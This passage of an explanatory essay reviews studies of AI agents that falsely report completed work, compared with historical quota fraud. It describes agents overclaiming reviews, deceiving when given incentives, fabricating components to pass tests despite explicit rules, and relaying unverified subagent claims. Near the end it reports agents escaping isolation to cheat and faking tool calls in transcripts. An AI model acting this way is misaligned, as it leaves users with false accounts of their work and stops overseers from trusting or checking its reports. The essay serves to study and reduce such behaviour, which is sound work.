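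The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the remaining files.

These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which may have made those models' results worse.

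### False reports in ordinary software work

Yang and colleagues studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3 percent) overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

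The 69.3 percent is a share of known bad claims, so it does not measure how often agents make them. To measure that, the researchers compared a separate sample of 435 work reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and agents used inside companies may behave differently.

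In many of the false reports, the agent had done part of the work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A third reported that a new fix was running and healthy, although the health check had examined the older version.

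After challenging a report, users needed a median of three more messages to deal with the problem. A developer who does not challenge the report may pass the mistake on, because whoever resumes the work will probably read the report rather than retrace the steps behind it.

Sediqin and colleagues checked agents' claims by rerunning the grading programs on saved work. They could regrade 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional assignments. The number of tasks with a confirmed false claim of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 29 of Sonnet's 55 tasks, the false claim did not involve a concrete defect. Typically, the agent had reported that every check passed when its own figures were slightly too low. Without such cases, the range is 15 to 38, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the most.

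The three studies used different tasks and definitions, so their rates cannot be ranked. All three found false reports with models from several developers and on tasks that were not designed to elicit them.

The errors also tend to overstate how much work was finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, a model called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations in order, just after a grader had told it that none of the citations matched.

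### A false report is not proof of a lie

A Soviet director who reported 100 tons after producing 70 normally knew the report was false. It is much harder to establish whether an AI agent knows this, and most of these studies do not test for it. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false when the agent's own transcript contradicts it, regardless of why the agent made the claim. Sediqin and colleagues use the word "lie", but state that their method shows only that a report was false, not that the agent knew it was.

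Better evidence comes from changing the circumstances while keeping the facts the same. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a neutral version and one that adds an inducement to mislead. The inducement may be pressure (such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement), an incentive (such as a better ranking), an opportunity (such as a system that trusts the agent's own account), or a conflict between the truth and another instruction. The agent receives the relevant facts in both versions, including any error message from a failed tool.

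Average rates of deception for the nine models rose sharply with an inducement:

| Type of task | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with several stages | 31% | 87% |

The increase suggests that many of the false reports were more than simple mistakes, because an inducement should make little difference to an agent that has only misunderstood the facts. It does not prove that the models knew they were deceiving anyone. Some of the inducements are themselves instructions, such as an order to preserve an earlier conclusion, and a model may follow them without internally representing the result as a lie. Another language model also judged which answers were deceptive, although it agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a sample of 100.

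Some agents have written out a rule immediately before breaking it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents software that needed a component they could not legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent altered them or invented a replacement. One agent recalled that its instructions forbade replacements, then decided to create one anyway because this was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another repeated the rule and acknowledged that it should report failure, but then also reasoned its way to creating a replacement.

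Matter cautions that those notes show what an agent wrote before acting and not necessarily why it acted, even though they would make a person look guilty. Matter also counted a run as fabrication whenever the tests passed, even if the agent openly described its replacement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents break an explicit rule to pass a test than that they conceal doing so.

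### Training or poor self-checking

Smyth and colleagues offer the training explanation only as a possibility. They suggest that graders may reward the appearance of completion, or that training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report. If the tasks are that easy, training would never distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks.

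Poor self-checking is the main alternative explanation for these false reports. An agent may run a narrow test, take the result as proof of something broader, and report success by mistake. Many of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe fit this explanation, including the plug-in that passed a test with a stand-in. Matter cites a study called DeployBench in which 102 of 181 failures occurred because agents stopped after checks that did not fully verify the task.

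Poor self-checking could also explain the one-sided errors in *AgentSWE*, because it would produce far more false reports of success than of failure even if training had never rewarded claims of success. An agent that wrongly believes its work is unfinished will usually keep working, while one that wrongly believes it has finished will stop and write its report. The pattern seems to favour the training explanation because random mistakes should sometimes make an agent report failure when it has succeeded, but an agent that makes this mistake would usually keep working instead of reporting it.

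OverclaimBench provides a better way to separate the two explanations. False claims of a complete review were roughly as common among agents that had read under a tenth of the material as among those that had read almost everything. If agents had merely lost track of a few files, most false claims should have come from nearly complete reviews. A small lapse in checking does not easily explain how an agent could overlook nine tenths of its task, but the agent might still have formed a wrong impression from a list of file names or a search result.

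Prompting an agent to check its work also helps. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a simple detector on the internal states of three small open models. When the detector signalled a high risk of a false report, the system prompted the agent to review its own record and correct any claims that the record did not support. This reduced false reports of completion by an average of 40.6 percent. The agents already had the evidence they needed, which supports the self-checking explanation. But the system also told them to replace an unsupported report with an honest statement of its limits, so permission to admit failure may explain part of the improvement.

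The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models overclaim less, though they should be better at checking themselves. Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, capability had no effect on overclaiming within the Claude or GPT models. On a second set of tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found fewer confirmed false claims in Claude Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5, and in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the improvement between the GPT models was clear enough to rule out chance with much confidence. Newer models may also differ in how their developers rewarded honest reports, as well as in ability.

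The explanations are also compatible, because a grader that rewards confident reports does little to reinforce careful checking. Training probably explains more of the sweeping false claims in OverclaimBench, while weak self-checking explains more of the half-true reports in ordinary software work. A convincing test would be to train copies of the same model on the same tasks and change only how the final report is scored.

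### Rewarding honest reports

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI made one such change after attributing false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. In the example above, this is like raising the score for an honest report of unfinished work.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still explicitly claimed a complete review in 48 percent of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, and misled the user, either by such a claim or by silence, in 94 percent. The problem persisted after the change, but the change may have helped, since nobody tested the same models without it. Reviewing a long set of files is also quite different from attempting an impossible task, so an agent may learn to report that a file does not exist without learning to report that it stopped reading halfway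 through.

OpenAI has also experimented with what it calls confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by four OpenAI researchers, sets out the reasoning behind the method. In a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, they explain that the model produces a second output after its main answer, which the grader rewards solely for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its main answer even if the confession reveals that the answer was false. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and collect a reward.

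Suppose an agent has already scored 1 by falsely claiming to have finished a task. Confessing earns it another 1, for a total of 2. Denying it also earns another 1 if nobody checks, but earns nothing more if the grader detects the lie. Honesty therefore scores higher on average at any rate of checking above zero, whereas the original scheme needed a rate above 35 percent.

This advantage depends on the grader recognising a true confession. If it cannot tell a full confession from an admission of some trivial fault, the model can earn the same reward by admitting only the trivial fault. The scheme also leaves the reward for the original false claim in place, so a user who reads only the main answer is no better informed. A confession is more useful than the true harvest figures that Xue Muqiao advised China's provincial statisticians to keep in 1958, because the training makes the model produce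 one every time. Somebody still has to read it, however. Barak and colleagues hypothesised that such training will produce fully honest confessions.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. A grader would give the same credit for the work however the agent described it, then score the description against the record. The grader would penalise excessive hedging as well as overstatement, because an agent could otherwise avoid every false claim by reporting almost nothing.

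They also built an automatic detector that compares reports with the record. It found 87 percent of the claims that human reviewers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. If a grader with that detection rate examined every report in the earlier example, a false claim would score about −0.74 on average, compared with 0.3 for honesty. But the researchers warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. If agents learned to write false claims that it caught less than 35 percent of the time, overclaiming would again score higher than honesty on average.

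Other experiments have changed the agent's instructions or tools instead of its reward. In Matter's main experiment, both models invented the missing component in all 16 of their runs. Giving them a tool for reporting problems made no difference, because neither model used it. When the tool was combined with an explicit ban on replacements, and the run ended as soon as the agent reported a problem, neither model invented the component in any of its 16 runs.

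In an earlier round, removing the demand for success from the instructions did not help. Matter asked some agents to make the tests pass and others only to report whether they passed. Agents in both groups invented the component in all 24 runs. This suggests that the tendency to make tests pass did not come from the wording of the task, and training is an obvious candidate. The evidence for any broader claim is weak because it comes from only two models and a handful of fictional projects.

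Developers now report on overclaiming in the system cards they publish with new models. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. These scores are also self-reported, and a developer benefits when its model looks honest, but outside researchers can test the released models, as OverclaimBench shows.

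### When one agent summarises others

An agent can divide a task among subagents, which each do part of it and report back. The main agent then writes a single report for the user. Chinese communes and counties passed their harvest figures up a similar chain, where each level could add to an exaggeration from below.

A county could raise a claim of 200 tons to 250, but a main agent cannot inflate a subagent's claim that a task is complete. Instead, the main agent's report could hide more unfinished work as the number of subagents increases. If each of ten subagents independently has a 10 percent chance of overclaiming, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one report is false. If one is false and the main agent accepts all ten, it will declare the whole task complete when it is not.

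Smyth and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In another 1,200 runs with six models, they told agents either to use subagents or to do all the work themselves. Agents that used subagents more often opened every file and made fewer explicit false claims overall. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than when the agents worked alone.

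The experiment does not show where these false reports began. A subagent may have overclaimed to the main agent, or the main agent may have turned several accurate partial reports into a claim of full coverage. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been the harder ones. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Yang and colleagues leave to future research whether false claims spread into later work and through groups of agents.

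### How far the comparison with quotas holds

An agent in training and a Soviet director both supply reports that affect their own score or pay, and weak checks can make a false report more rewarding than a true one. Both can most easily mislead someone who sees only the result. Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that deception was less common in coding tasks than in long projects because tests can expose a false claim about code.

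Fear seems to matter less for agents. In the tool-use tasks of *DECEPEVAL*, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in seven. Claude Opus 5 deceived 59 percent of the time with an incentive alone but 19 percent with all four kinds of inducement combined, because it refused the task more often. Refusing was more dangerous for an official in Zhenyuan in 1958. But a threat in a prompt is a poor substitute for the threat of prison, and these results are weak evidence of how agents would respond to whatever in their training most resembles punishment.

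Unlike a Soviet manager, an agent earns no bonus when a user accepts its report and faces no higher quota after good results, so it has no obvious reason to hide them. Its habits come from the scores it received in training. A director who heard that inspectors were coming could become honest the same month. More frequent checks on a finished agent will catch more false reports, but they will not change its habits unless the developer uses the results in training. However, agents do respond to what they learn about checks while working. In *DECEPEVAL*, tasks that described weak verification produced more deception than the neutral versions.

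These studies also don't describe anything like the patronage that sustained the Ryazan fraud, in which officials trusted a powerful superior to protect them. A closer parallel is the risk that a grader built from the same family of models as an agent will share the agent's blind spots or favour its style, making the grader less independent than it looks. Sediqin and colleagues found no sign of such leniency in their own study. They used an OpenAI model to judge whether agents had reached their answers without doing the work, and it flagged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol most often, on 49 tasks. The researchers checked all 49 by hand and agreed with every verdict.

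The largest difference is in the evidence. Harrison could study Soviet fraud only through exposed cases, while Yang and colleagues could sample ordinary reports and check them against the record. A grader can also examine an agent's saved files repeatedly, whereas nobody can reweigh the Chinese harvest of 1958. When Sediqin and colleagues ran each grading program five times on the same files, it gave the same verdict every time.

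An attempt's saved files and transcript are better evidence of whether its report was true than a second run is. When agents attempted the same 50 tasks five times, the result changed between passing, partial success and failure on 18 to 46 percent of them, depending on the model. A successful second attempt therefore does not show that the first report was true.

A transcript is an independent record only if the agent cannot alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expecting a grader to read their transcripts had tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
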